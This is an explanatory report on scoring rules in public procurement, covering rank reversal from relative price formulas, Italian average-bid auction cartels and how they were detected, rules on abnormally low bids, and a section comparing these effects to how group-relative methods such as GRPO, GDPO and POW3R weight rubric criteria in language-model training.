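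In *En logisk fälla* ("A logical trap"), a report for the Swedish Competition Authority, Lunander (2009) argues that the published weights therefore give bidders very little guidance. A firm choosing between A's offer and B's offer could not tell which would do better without guessing the lowest price in the tender, even if it knew what its main rival would bid.

Lunander calculates the lowest price at which two bids tie, which he calls the shift price. If Q stands for quality points, P for price and W for the maximum price points, then

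shift price = (Q of A − Q of B) × P of A × P of B ÷ (W × (P of A − P of B))

In the example this is 7 × 100 × 80 ÷ (40 × 20) = €70. B ranks ahead of A if the lowest bid is above €70, and behind A if it is below.

Whether a very low bid from a third firm helps the cheaper or the more expensive of A and B depends on the formula. Some buyers use a linear formula, where price points equal the maximum times (2 − own price ÷ lowest price). With this formula, the low bid widens the gap in points between A and B, which helps the cheaper firm. Other formulas use the highest or the average price, and in an average-bid auction closeness to the average decides who wins.

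### What a partner could do on purpose

Suppose C is secretly working with A. C bids €40 with a plan so poor that it is bound to lose, and A wins at €100, so the city pays €20 an hour more than B would have charged. Without C, A would have to bid just under €97 to beat B, but with C in the tender it could raise its price to €123 and still win, which leaves money to share with C.

The scheme has some practical obstacles. Bids are sealed, so A and C have to guess B's price and quality marks. C has to meet the minimum requirements, and the city may question such a low price. C might also win by accident and have to do the work for €40.

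A quality threshold makes the scheme even harder. If the city rejects any bid with less than 60 percent of the quality points, C needs at least 36 points. With exactly 36, C has to bid between €60 and €70, because it would win the contract itself with a lower price and B would stay in front with a higher one.

Formulas that include the highest price are easier to manipulate, because a firm that quotes a very high price runs no risk of winning. In 2008 the Swedish energy markets regulator bought communications advice using a scale that ran from the lowest price offered to the highest. Lunander recalculated the scores of the eleven bids and found that if one firm had asked for 8,300 kronor instead of 1,500, the differences between the other prices would have barely affected the scores, and the bid with the best quality would have won.

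Buyers sometimes score quality relative to the other bids too. When two Swedish agencies hired IT consultants in 2009, they gave points for capacity in proportion to the highest capacity on offer. Accenture offered so many consultants that its capacity index was nearly 13 times the average of its rivals, who got almost no points for capacity. It took the fifth and last place on the contract despite having the highest price. According to Lunander, if its index had been 40 instead of 180, it would still have had full points for capacity but would have finished eighth. In the same tender, the top two firms would have swapped places if the lowest hourly rate had been 625 kronor instead of 655. Lunander does not suggest that anyone planned this.

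He also concedes in his report that earlier warnings about partners who dump prices lacked empirical support and could easily look academic. Sweden's procurement board still advised public buyers in 2005 to avoid relative scoring because of the risk of dumping.

### How often a losing bid could decide a tender

The best evidence on how often a new losing bid could change the winner comes from the Netherlands. In *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2022) collected 303 tenders, 252 of them from HIS, a buying office that serves six Dutch ministries. For 211 tenders with relative scoring, they calculated the price at which a new losing bid would have changed the winner. Such a bid was possible in 14.2 percent of the tenders that used the common formula and 10.2 percent of those that used the linear formula.

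| Kind of tender | Winner changes after adding a losing bid |
|---|---|
| No quality threshold | 19.0% |
| Quality threshold | 8.1% |
| Price weight below 20% | 4.4% |
| Price weight 20 to 40% | 20.0% |
| Price weight 40 to 60% | 19.2% |
| Price weight above 60% (15 tenders) | 0% |
| Two or three bids | 10.5% |
| Four or more bids | 17.5% |

The headline figure of about 1 in 5 is for tenders without a quality threshold. All the added bids were fictional, and the researchers chose their prices to produce a reversal wherever one was possible. The figure therefore measures how many tenders a losing bid at the right price could have reversed, and it is not evidence that anyone submitted such a bid. On average, the fictional bids were 42 percent cheaper than the lowest real bid, which many buyers would find suspicious. In 75 of the 211 tenders, no such bid could have reversed the result, because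 the winner had both the best price and the best quality.

When Schotanus and colleagues removed the cheapest bid from each tender in a second analysis, the ranking at the top changed in only 2.4 percent of cases. They then simulated tenders, 10,000 at a time, to see what raises this rate. Without a threshold, the rate was close to 4 percent when price had a weight of 50 to 70 percent, and it fell towards zero when either price or quality dominated. It rose from 2.1 percent with three bids to 4.8 percent with eight. Variation in prices mattered even more. With a standard deviation of 5 percent of the average price, the top ranking almost never changed, and raising the standard deviation from 20 to 30 percent more than doubled the rate.

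Lunander's Swedish data show the same contrast between adding and removing bids. In 46 of 82 tenders, a different lowest price would have changed the winner's ranking, but that price was on average 55 percent below the lowest real bid. Removing the cheapest bid would have mattered in just one tender. This share isn't comparable with the Dutch figures, because Lunander left out tenders in which the winner was best on both price and quality, and he did not check that the new cheapest bid would lose. He concludes that a realistic change in the lowest price would seldom have changed the result. In a few tenders, though, a cut of 5 to 10 percent would have been enough.

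### Why buyers keep relative formulas

Buyers usually defend relative formulas by saying that rank reversal is a theoretical problem, or that it will not happen in the tender at hand. Stilger and colleagues largely agree. They collected 38 formulas, 24 of them relative, and tested 22 of the relative ones on 315 tenders with at least three bids.

With the common formula, removing the winner put someone other than the runner-up in first place in 1.9 percent of tenders. Removing a losing bid changed the winner (a rank reversal) in 0.07 percent of cases, apparently one reversal in about 1,500 removals. Buyers also rarely disqualify a bid after announcing the ranking. But Stilger and colleagues only removed bids, so they didn't test what happens if a partner adds one before the deadline.

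When a bid drops out, the result can be hard to explain to the losers. Stilger and colleagues describe a Dutch municipality that rejected its winning supplier after the first delivery because the product lacked a promised feature. The municipality reapplied its relative formula to the two remaining bids, and the firm that had come third beat the firm that had come second. The runner-up sued and lost, and lost again on appeal in Arnhem, because every bidder had known the formula. The court said, however, that the municipality should have made clearer what it would do if it excluded a supplier.

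A better argument for relative formulas is that buyers often don't know what a fair price is. Absolute scoring rules out rank reversal, but the buyer usually has to set the scale in advance. Suppose the city announces that €60 or less earns all 40 points, €140 or more earns none, and the points fall in a straight line in between. A then gets 20 + 52 = 72 and B gets 30 + 45 = 75, whatever C bids. But if the city misjudges the market and gives full points to anything up to €100, A and B tie on price and A wins on quality alone. Ten of the 14 absolute formulas that Stilger and colleagues examined need an input such as a price range or a reference price. Relative formulas can instead use the lowest bid, which gives the buyer at least some evidence of what the market can offer.

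Lunander prefers to put a price on quality, which avoids a points scale for price. If the city values each quality point at €2, A's 7 extra points are worth €14, less than the €20 difference in price, so B wins. Che's model uses the same kind of score. Some critics objected to pricing quality in Swedish courts, arguing that the law required weights in percentages, while others attacked relative scoring as not transparent. As of 2009, the courts had accepted both methods.

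It is also possible to use the lowest bid as a reference without any risk of reversal. One formula in Stilger and colleagues' collection takes away half of the maximum price points each time a bid's price doubles relative to the lowest:

price points = maximum points × (1 − ½ × log₂(own price ÷ lowest price))

The logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, so a change in the lowest price changes A's and B's scores by the same number of points. With the figures above, A leads B by 0.56 points whether or not C bids. The price points can become negative, and the buyer has to leave them negative, because rounding them up to zero could bring back rank reversal.

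Absolute scoring may also attract better bids. Stilger and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Albano and colleagues examined Italian government IT purchases and suggested that price competition may be stronger when bidders can predict their own scores. Relative scoring encourages firms to guess what others will do. Schotanus and colleagues point out that when a buyer scores several prices relatively, a firm can bid very low on one price to gain a large lead and recover the money on another, much as contractors do with unbalanced bids.

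Schotanus and colleagues reported in 2022 that Portugal prohibited relative scoring in public tenders, while South Africa required it for price whenever a contract had several criteria. The researchers would allow it only in exceptional cases, for example when price has a very low or very high weight and the buyer knows little about the market. Their findings persuaded HIS, which now uses relative scoring only exceptionally.

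### When the other bids are other answers

In GRPO training, each answer is scored relative to the other answers in its group. Standard GRPO adds up each answer's rubric points, then adjusts every total by the same mean and standard deviation, so the rest of the group doesn't affect which of two answers ranks higher.

The other answers still affect what the policy learns. In the warfarin example, the answer with the dangerous advice scored 0.80, above the group's mean of 0.71, so training made it more likely. If the weakest answer had been perfect, the mean would have been 0.85 and training would have made the dangerous answer less likely.

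Some newer methods adjust each criterion separately according to how much the answers in the group differ on it, and these methods can change the order. One is GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They wanted to fix a loss of information in GRPO. Suppose a group has two answers, one of which meets no criteria. GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or two, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. GDPO normalizes each criterion before adding them up:

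advantage on criterion k = (score on k − group mean on k) ÷ group standard deviation on k

total advantage = w₁ × advantage on criterion 1 + w₂ × advantage on criterion 2 + …

A final step rescales the totals across the whole training batch, which does not affect their order.

Take a rubric with two criteria of equal weight and a group of five answers. X meets only the first criterion, written (1,0), and Y meets only the second, (0,1). Two more answers meet neither. The fifth answer varies:

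| | Fifth answer is (1,0) | Fifth answer is (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation on criterion 1 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation on criterion 2 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| GDPO total for X | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| GDPO total for Y | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| Standard GRPO advantage for X and Y | 0.82 each | 0.82 each |

X and Y are the same in both columns, but changing the fifth answer reverses their order. Like C in the tender, the fifth answer has this effect without coming first in either group. Under GDPO, X leads Y by w₁ ÷ σ₁ − w₂ ÷ σ₂, where w is a criterion's stated weight and σ is its standard deviation in the group. A criterion's effective weight is therefore w ÷ σ. In the first column, Y would stay ahead even if the developer gave the first criterion 20 percent more weight than the second. In a group of 16, a criterion that only one answer meets counts about twice as much as one that half of them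 meet.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, with a few separate rewards such as correctness and length. For a small Qwen model, average accuracy on a tool-use benchmark was 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO. Those rewards were not rubrics, but *APE* (2026) applies GDPO to something quite close to a rubric, a judge that scores generated images on separate test points. *CompoWorld* (2026) also gives more weight to criteria that fewer answers meet.

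### Methods that reward disagreement

Other methods instead give more weight to criteria on which answers differ. A criterion that every answer meets, or that none does, adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out of the advantage. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, found that for models not yet trained on the rubrics, about half of all criteria were met by every answer or by none, including about half of those with the highest weights. Their method, POW3R, moves weight towards criteria on which the policy's answers still differ.

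POW3R gives each criterion a multiplier that starts at 1. After each epoch, which is one pass through the training prompts, it updates the multiplier in four steps:

1. Find the share p of the answers to the prompt that met the criterion, and calculate its spread, g = √(p(1 − p) + 0.0001).
2. Divide g by the weighted average spread of the criteria in the same category, such as truthfulness or style.
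3. Average the result with 1, and keep it between 0.67 and 1.5.
4. Set the new multiplier to 80 percent of the old one plus 20 percent of the result of step 3.

The reward is the weighted share of criteria met in each category, with every weight multiplied by its current multiplier, averaged over the categories.

The multipliers stay fixed while POW3R scores a group, so the fifth answer cannot affect the order within its own group. It has only a slight effect on the next epoch. If the two criteria are in the same category and the fifth answer is (1,0), an answer like X will score 0.505 next time and an answer like Y will score 0.495. If the fifth answer is (0,1), those scores are swapped. Because the multipliers are limited, POW3R can never reverse the order of two weights in a category if one is more than about 2.2 times the other.

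Even a difference of 0.01 can matter, because GRPO magnifies small differences. Suppose that in the next epoch the policy writes two answers like X and two like Y. All four would tie under equal weights, but POW3R's weights give the answers like X an advantage of +1 and those like Y an advantage of −1. The advantages would be just as large if one pair were excellent and the other useless.

DIVA, a related method that *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses for comparison, adjusts its weights immediately to the current group. It ignores the stated weights and gives each criterion a weight almost equal to its variance in that group. If the fifth answer is (1,0), X scores about 0.6 and Y about 0.4, and if it is (0,1), the scores swap. *RuACT* (2026) tests a milder version inspired by POW3R, which multiplies the stated weights by factors from the current group. In the example,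 the factors are 1.48 for the first criterion and 1.32 for the second.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rewards each answer relative to the others in its group. The judge compares answers in pairs on one criterion, and an answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the judge is consistent, extra answers cannot reverse the order of two others. But suppose the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. X beats Y when they are alone, but if the group also contains two answers like Z, X wins one of its three comparisons and Y wins two, so Y gets the higher reward. The average reward is always about one half, so it does not measure whether the answers are improving.

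One policy writes all the answers, so there is no collusion between bidders. The fifth answer is just another sample that happens to meet one criterion or the other. Some of the swaps will cancel out over many groups, but the change in effective weights will not, because GDPO systematically favours criteria that very few or nearly all answers meet, while POW3R and DIVA favour those on which the answers are evenly split. A developer who gives a criterion a weight of 10 has the same problem as the Swedish buyers, because the effect of that weight depends partly on the other entries.

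The judge's errors can also affect the weights. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that any consistent bias in its verdicts will influence where POW3R directs training. Random errors could do harm too. If a judge decided a criterion by coin toss, about half of the answers would pass, which is the largest possible spread, and DIVA would tend to give that criterion more weight than any other.

Fixed weights avoid these problems, but they put much of the reward on criteria the policy currently can't learn from. In Tyagi and colleagues' tests with a small Qwen model that reads images, POW3R scored 48.8 percent on held-out prompts, compared with 47.9 percent for the same category-balanced reward without multipliers and 47.1 percent for a plain weighted sum. The gain is modest, but the scores were computed with the fixed weights and came from a different judge than the one used in training. POW3R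 also sets its multipliers before the policy writes the answers they apply to, much as a public buyer has to publish its scoring rule before the bids come in.

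## Abnormally low bids and the rules meant to stop them

Firm C bid €40 an hour to lose, but other firms bid that low because they want the contract, even at a price that doesn't cover their costs. A buyer calls a bid abnormally low when it doubts that anyone could do the work for that price. Italy tried to stop such bids with a formula that excluded the lowest prices, and construction firms in Turin formed cartels to exploit the formula.

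### Why firms bid below cost

Some firms expect to be paid more than they bid. Once work has begun, the buyer may prefer to pay extra rather than leave a road half-finished while it finds a new contractor. Italian law allows extra payments only in exceptional cases, such as design errors, but buyers paid for overruns on more than half of the road contracts that Decarolis studied in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (2018).

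A firm can push harder for extra money if it would lose little by walking away. In Decarolis's model, firms face the same uncertain costs but different penalties for defaulting. Suppose a road job costs €900,000, with a 20 percent chance of a nasty surprise that adds another €300,000. A solid firm would lose more by defaulting than by finishing the job, so it has to cover the average cost. Its break-even bid is

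900,000 + 0.2 × 300,000 = €960,000

A firm with few assets would lose only €20,000 by defaulting, so it plans to walk away if the surprise comes. It breaks even at the price where its profit in the good case balances the penalty in the bad one:

0.8 × (price − 900,000) = 0.2 × 20,000, so price = €905,000

The weaker firm can bid €55,000 less although it is no better at building roads. If it wins, the buyer has a one in five chance of being left without a contractor. Such firms do benefit the buyer somewhat, because solid rivals have to cut their margins to compete. None of the firms in Decarolis's data defaulted, perhaps because buyers agreed to pay more first.

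Guarantees can make default more expensive. In Italy they typically covered only about a fifth of the contract's value, but US federal law requires a bond for the full amount.

Firms also bid low when they are desperate for work, since a small loss can be better than leaving crews and machines idle. Ballesteros-Pérez, Skitmore and colleagues (2016), in *Scoring rules and competitive behavior in best value construction auctions*, compared Spanish bids from the boom years with bids from seven auctions in 2009 and 2010. Firms bid more aggressively after the recession began, though seven auctions is a small sample.

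Other low bids are mistakes. Suppose a job will cost €1 million and five equally efficient firms estimate that cost at €900,000, €950,000, €1,000,000, €1,050,000 and €1,100,000. Each adds 5 percent for profit. The first firm wins at €945,000 and loses €55,000, even though the estimates were right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse.

A surprisingly low price can also come from a firm with a better method, and a buyer that rejects the bid loses a real saving. The buyer cannot tell from the price alone whether the firm has a better method or will try to renegotiate later. Rubric rewards have no direct equivalent of renegotiation, because the judge scores a finished answer.

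### What a very low price is worth in points

The school-cleaning tender shows how much poor quality a very low price can outweigh. Suppose the city awards its 40 price points by the common relative formula and keeps the other 60 points for quality. Bid B asks for €1,000,000 and has 51 quality points. Now a new firm, D, makes the lowest bid:

| D's price | D's price points | B's price points | Quality points D needs to beat B |
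|---|---|---|---|
| €800,000 | 40 | 32 | more than 43 |
| €500,000 | 40 | 20 | more than 31 |
| €250,000 | 40 | 10 | more than 21 |
| €1 | 40 | almost 0 | more than 11 |

D gets 40 points for price in every row. Cutting its price further helps only because it takes points away from B. At €1, D can win with less than a fifth of the quality points.

If D bids zero, every other bid gets zero points for price, and D's own price score is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The logarithmic formula avoids rank reversal but gives even worse results at extreme prices. If D bids €1, B's price points fall to about −359, so D wins even with no points for quality.

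Under the city's original absolute scale, D gains no points by bidding below €800,000, so it needs more than 32 quality points to beat Bid A's total of 72. But the scale does not measure whether D can clean the schools for the price it bid.

### What Turin gained by taking the lowest price

Italian public works contracts show how much of the saving from a low bid remains when the job is done. Buyers publish a reserve price, the most they will pay, and firms bid percentage discounts off it. In the early 2000s, national rules required cities and counties to award most contracts below about €5 million by average-bid auction, which automatically rejects the largest discounts.

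In January 2003, after a case of collusion became public, the city of Turin began awarding contracts to the bidder offering the largest discount that the city's engineers found credible. The county of Turin followed two months later. The central government's court challenge to the change kept other buyers from copying it until July 2006.

Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, used this difference in timing to estimate the effect of the switch, subtracting the change among buyers that kept the old system from the change in Turin. The average winning discount rose from 17.1 to 31.0 percent of the reserve price in Turin and fell from 12.8 to 12.4 percent among the other buyers, which suggests an effect of about 14 percentage points. Cost overruns rose from 5.8 to 13.9 percent in Turin and from 5.3 to 8.0 percent among the other buyers, which suggests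 an effect of roughly 5.5 points.

A simple subtraction could mislead if Turin differed from the other buyers in ways that changed over time. Decarolis therefore compared it with buyers of similar population or experience, since larger and more experienced buyers were the ones that chose to switch once they were free to. The estimates also adjust for the year and the type of contract:

| Effect of the switch | City of Turin | County of Turin |
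|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the reserve price | +12 to 14 points | about +8 points |
| Cost overrun, as a share of the reserve price | +4 to 7 points | about a third of the city's, not statistically significant |
| Delay, as a share of the agreed time | +19 to 39 points | about a third of the city's, not statistically significant |
| Days taken to choose a winner | +24 to 34 | +35 to 59 |

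Renegotiation erased half or more of the initial savings according to the abstract, but a third to a half according to the detailed estimates for the city. Either way, the switch saved money. After overruns, the final cost fell by about 8 percent of the reserve price, or €80,000 to €100,000 per contract. These figures exclude the cost of the delays to drivers.

The evidence is stronger for the lower prices than for the worse performance. When Decarolis added controls that varied over time for each buyer, the effect on discounts persisted, but the effects on overruns and delays were no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

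### What it takes to check a low bid

Under the lowest-price system, the buyer's engineers examine the largest discount first. If it looks unrealistic, they ask the firm to justify its price, then either accept the explanation or reject the bid and move on to the next one. Under rules introduced in 2006, the firm gets at least 15 days to answer in writing and at least five more to respond to the engineers' comments. The buyer must then give at least three days' notice of a meeting. Buyers rejected the largest discount in about 10 percent of these auctions.

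Decarolis uses the time between opening the bids and choosing a winner as a rough measure of how thoroughly a buyer checks them. By this measure, the county of Turin increased its checks more than the city did, and its contracts performed better. Its discounts also rose less, which fits the theory that a firm has a reason to bid higher if it might lose the contract because its price looks too low.

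A comparison of just two buyers is weak evidence that the checks made the difference. The county depended more on transfers from the state and was less able to pay for overruns. Roads were also one of its few core tasks, so it may have managed its contractors more carefully.

Checking also costs money. Two engineers working for 58 days would cost about €19,000, and a rejected firm might sue. A large city can spread the cost of engineers and lawyers over many tenders, but a small town can't. After 2006, the time taken to award a contract increased about twice as much for buyers forced to switch to the lowest price as for those that chose to. Small buyers complained that they lacked the staff, and Milan complained that the delays threatened its preparations for Expo 2015. In 2011 the government allowed average-bid auctions again for contracts up to €5 million. Decarolis would rather have moved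 the checks to a county or regional office.

### Letting an average decide

Screening bids with a formula is faster than having an engineer review them and leaves less room for favouritism. In a survey of procurement rules, Decarolis found that Chile, China, Colombia, Italy, Japan, Peru, Switzerland and Taiwan had rules that eliminated abnormal bids automatically, as did agencies in Florida and New York. Belgium, Germany, Spain and several other countries used formulas only to flag bids for review. Germany's federal purchasing agency, for example, asked for an explanation if the lowest price was more than 20 percent below the second lowest.

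Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, explain the Italian version of the average-bid auction:

1. Rank the bids by discount.
2. Set aside the lowest 10 percent and the highest 10 percent, and average the rest. Call this average A1.
3. Average the remaining discounts that are above A1. Call this A2.
4. Give the contract to the largest discount below A2.

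Suppose 50 firms offer discounts of 1 percent, 2 percent and so on up to 50 percent. The buyer sets aside the five smallest and the five largest discounts. The other 40 run from 6 to 45 percent and average 25.5 percent, which is A1. The discounts from 26 to 45 percent average 35.5 percent, which is A2. The firm offering 35 percent wins, and the buyer pays it 65 percent of the reserve price. If the largest discount had won, the buyer would have paid 50 percent.

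A firm in this auction has to guess where the average will fall, which depends on what the other firms guess. It gains nothing by being the cheapest. If each firm can make only one bid, the only equilibrium is for everyone to offer no discount. The auction then becomes a lottery at the full reserve price, and any firm that offers a discount on its own is certain to lose. In practice, firms looked at past results and bid close to them. In Turin, most discounts were near 17 or 18 percent.

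A high price and a random winner make default less likely, but the buyer often hires a firm with higher costs. Decarolis estimated firms' costs from lowest-price auctions and simulated how average-bid auctions would have allocated similar work. The average-bid auctions failed to pick the lowest bidder in two thirds of cases, and the average cost of doing the work was about a sixth higher. This estimate accounts for collusion and for the larger number of bidders that average-bid auctions attract.

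### How seven bids can beat forty-three

The average-bid rule protects buyers from a single extreme bid but not from a coordinated group. In an example from Conley and Decarolis, 43 independent firms offer discounts between 17 and 18 percent, and a group that controls seven more bids offers 18.1 percent once and 56 percent six times.

The buyer sets aside the five highest discounts, all 56 percent, but a sixth bid at 56 percent remains. If the independent firms average about 17.5 percent, that one bid raises A1 to about 18.5 percent, above all of their discounts and the group's 18.1 percent. The only remaining discount above A1 is 56 percent, so A2 is 56 percent. The largest discount below A2 is the group's 18.1 percent, so the group wins.

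The six extreme bids cannot win, so the group never has to do the work at less than half the reserve price. The group needs seven bids because the trimming removes five, one has to remain to move the average, and one has to win. With 100 bidders, it would need 12.

Firms can gain a lot by coordinating their bids. If 50 firms all offer no discount on a €300,000 contract, each has an expected revenue of €6,000. Seven of them sharing their revenue would expect €42,000 in total, but by coordinating they could win the contract with a tiny discount and receive almost the full €300,000.

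Some groups tried to push the average discount down, though this is harder than pushing it up because discounts can go far above the usual range but not below zero. When some groups pushed the average up and others pushed it down, an independent firm bidding near the usual discount could still win.

### The cartels and the tests that found them

In 2008 a Turin court convicted owners and managers of construction firms for rigging the city's average-bid auctions. The court documents describe 95 firms in eight cartels. They made up no more than 10 percent of the market but won about 80 percent of the auctions in the surrounding region of Piedmont between 2000 and 2003. Some members confessed, and police had recorded their calls. The bidders spoke of "supporting bids", which were too extreme to win but helped a partner.

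Each firm could submit only one bid, so a group needed several companies to submit several bids. Some cartel members had the same shareholders, managers or street address, and mothers, sisters or wives of the convicted men formally owned some of the firms.

Because the court had established who was in each cartel, Conley and Decarolis could use 276 Turin auctions to check two statistical tests. The first, a test of participation, counts how often many members of a suspected group enter the same auction and compares this with the count for random groups of firms of similar size, location and legal qualifications. In the largest cartels, up to 16 members entered the same auction, while comparison groups almost never had more than ten members in one auction.

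The second test looks at the bids:

1. Remove the group's bids and recalculate the trimmed average.
2. Do the same for many comparison groups.
3. See whether removing the suspected group shifts the average unusually far.
4. Repeat this over several auctions, so that one odd result does not decide the matter.

All eight cartels showed unusual patterns of participation, and the bid test detected six of them. One of the two it missed had rarely coordinated its bids and had received lighter penalties. The other miss is more worrying, because the test examined the members that appeared together most often, and in this cartel those were the designated winners, who bid normally. The extreme bids came from different partners who joined occasionally.

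Conley and Decarolis then looked at 802 average-bid auctions held in northern Italy between 2005 and 2010. They used shared owners, managers, subcontracts and joint bids to identify 49 possible groups. The participation test flagged 42 and the bid test flagged five. At least five members of a group flagged by the participation test took part in 64 percent of the auctions. For groups flagged by the bid test, the figure was 34 percent. No court had examined these groups, so the figures show suspicious behaviour and not proven collusion.

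The groups hurt firms outside them but may have saved buyers money, because they competed with one another and often had to push discounts up to win. The average winning discount of 13.4 percent was worth about €42,000 per auction compared with a theoretical lottery in which nobody offers a discount. Lowest-price auctions in the same data had a higher average discount, 28.9 percent.

When buyers moved to lowest-price auctions, the average number of bidders fell from 51 to seven. Conley and Decarolis suspect that some of the missing firms had existed mainly to supply extra bids, which are useless when the lowest price wins. In a few cases, two firms at the same address had bid together in almost every average-bid auction, but only one of them entered the lowest-price auctions.

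Inefficient firms also left, and the data cannot cleanly separate them from the other firms that left. Of 1,482 firms that could have bid in nearby lowest-price auctions, about half never did, and the share was nearly the same inside and outside the suspected groups. After average-bid auctions returned in 2011, bidding patterns that looked like coordination returned too.

### How Spanish bidders respond to a cut-off

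A buyer can also exclude abnormally low prices and give the contract to the best remaining bid. In *Scoring rules and abnormally low bids criteria in construction tenders*, Ballesteros-Pérez, Skitmore and colleagues (2015) write this as a multiplier on the weighted sum. The multiplier is 1 for an acceptable price and 0 for an abnormally low one, so a disqualified bid scores zero whatever its quality.

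The buyer often sets the limit as a percentage below the average bid:

cut-off = (1 − t) × average price

If the average is €1,000,000 and t is 0.10, the buyer disqualifies any bid below €900,000. European buyers that use such a limit usually choose a t between 0.04 and 0.25.

Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues studied 124 Spanish auctions from 2003 to 2008, with 47 different combinations of scoring formulas and cut-offs. They judged how aggressively firms bid by comparing prices with cost estimates that one bidder had supplied for every auction. Bids were higher and closer together when the cut-off was tight than when it was loose or absent. The cut-off mattered about as much as the weight of price, and both generally mattered more than the shape of the price formula.

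We would expect this from firms that read the rules, but the study cannot rule out other explanations. Buyers chose their own rules, and those with simple jobs may have been more willing to accept a low price. The researchers also sorted each feature of the rules into just three levels, so their results show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

A cut-off based on the average has the same weakness as the Italian rule, because other bids can move it. Suppose five firms bid €88,000, €95,000, €97,000, €100,000 and €100,000. The average is €96,000, and with t at 0.10 the cut-off is €86,400, so the lowest bid is allowed. If a partner of the second firm adds a bid of €130,000, the average rises to about €101,700 and the cut-off to €91,500. This excludes the lowest bid, and in a price-only tender the second firm wins at €95,000. A fixed limit would prevent this, although firms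 could then bid exactly at the limit unless the buyer chose it by lot.

### The right to explain a low price

Under Article 69 of EU Directive 2014/24, a buyer must ask a firm to explain a bid that appears abnormally low. The firm can point to a cheaper production method, an original solution or unusually favourable conditions. The buyer may reject the bid only if the evidence does not account for the price, but must reject it if the price is low because the firm breaks environmental, social or labour law.

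The United Nations model law on procurement, which UNCITRAL adopted in 2011 as a template for national laws, takes a similar approach. The buyer has to ask for details in writing and consider the answer. It may then reject the bid if the price, together with the rest of the offer, raises concerns about whether the firm can perform the contract.

The same protection applies to a bid of zero. A Slovenian ministry rejected a firm's offer to provide access to a legal information system for €0, and the firm argued that the contract would help it reach a new market. In its *Tax-Fin-Lex* judgment of 2020, the European Court of Justice held that the ministry could not automatically reject a bid for being €0 and first had to ask the firm for an explanation under Article 69.

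Britain kept the principle when it replaced its EU-based rules in February 2025. The Procurement Act 2023 lets a buyer disregard an abnormally low bid, but only after giving the firm a chance to show it can do the work for the price. If the firm succeeds, the buyer must keep the bid in the tender.

A firm may be able to perform the contract because a foreign government is paying part of the cost. The EU treats this as a separate problem under its foreign-subsidy rules, which only the Commission enforces (Chambers, 2026). The European Parliament has asked the Commission for a clear, common method of assessing abnormally low prices, partly to help buyers deal with subsidised bids from outside the EU.

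On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the 2014 procurement directives. According to the press release in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), quality would normally have to count for at least 30 percent, or 50 percent in labour-intensive contracts. Buyers could depart from this if they explained how else they would secure quality. A higher weight for quality would make it harder to win on price alone, but it would not stop a firm from bidding low and asking for more money later.

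EU buyers now generally need a new tender if a change adds more than 50 percent to a contract's value. An earlier draft of the EU's procurement reform dropped this ceiling and only required buyers to publish such changes in advance, according to *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), a briefing on a leaked version by the law firm Clifford Chance. If the final law does the same, contractors will have more room to renegotiate. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and Clifford Chance did not expect it to apply before 2029.

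## Cut-offs, caps and steps in scoring scales

A firm that knows the lowest price a buyer will accept can bid exactly that price. Firms can respond in the same way to other scoring scales that have jumps, where a tiny change in the bid moves the score a lot, or flat stretches, where even a large change has no effect. A firm does best to bid just on the better side of a jump and to stop improving its bid where a flat stretch begins. Competing firms can therefore bid almost the same price even though their costs differ and they have never spoken to each other.

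### What a cap does to price competition

On the city's original price scale for school cleaning, each €10,000 off the price earns a point until the price reaches €800,000. Further cuts earn nothing. Suppose Firm E can do the cleaning for €700,000 and Firm F for €740,000. They offer the same quality and know each other's costs. Without the cap, E would have to bid just under €740,000 to be sure of winning. With the cap, both firms bid €800,000 and have to compete on quality instead.

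Suppose an extra quality point costs either firm €15,000. A point is worth only €10,000 on the city's scale, but neither firm has any other way to get ahead. Four extra points would use up F's profit, so E offers slightly more than four and wins.

| | No cap | Cap at €800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price the city pays | €740,000 | €800,000 |
| Extra quality points | 0 | 4 |
| Value of those points to the city | €0 | €40,000 |
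| E's profit | €40,000 | €40,000 |

The cap leaves the city €20,000 worse off and E no better off, because the money goes on quality that costs more than it is worth. But the cap also removes firms' incentive to bid €500,000 and hope for extra payments later.

A city could try to keep that protection by setting the cap far below any realistic price, but then some of the price points are out of reach. Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues show how this changes the weights. If W is the stated weight of price, and Q is the share of the price points that every bid gets or no bid can get, then

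true weight of price = W × (1 − Q) ÷ (1 − Q × W)

If all the cleaning bids fall between €800,000 and €1,000,000, every firm gets at least 20 of the 40 price points. Q is then 0.5, and the true weight of price is 25 percent instead of 40. A buyer can therefore announce one balance between price and quality and apply another, deliberately or not.

A pass mark for quality works like a cap for firms that compete mainly on price. If the city rejects any bid with fewer than 36 quality points, a firm that pays €15,000 for each extra point has a strong reason to reach 36 but little reason to exceed it. It would still aim a few points above 36, because evaluators mark the plan only after the bids are in.

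### Formulas with two slopes

Some price formulas still reward price cuts below a certain price, but with fewer points per euro. Suppose the city spreads 30 points evenly over prices from €1,200,000 down to €900,000, and the last 10 points evenly from there down to €500,000. To gain one point, a firm has to cut its price by €10,000 above €900,000 and by €40,000 below it.

A firm that can buy a quality point for €15,000 should cut its price to €900,000 and put any further money into quality. The same is true of every other firm whose next quality point costs between €10,000 and €40,000, provided it can afford the price, so bids should cluster at €900,000. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not a finding from real bids. The cluster would be less sharp if the bend depended on the average bid, because firms would have to guess where it would fall.

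### Price floors in Japan

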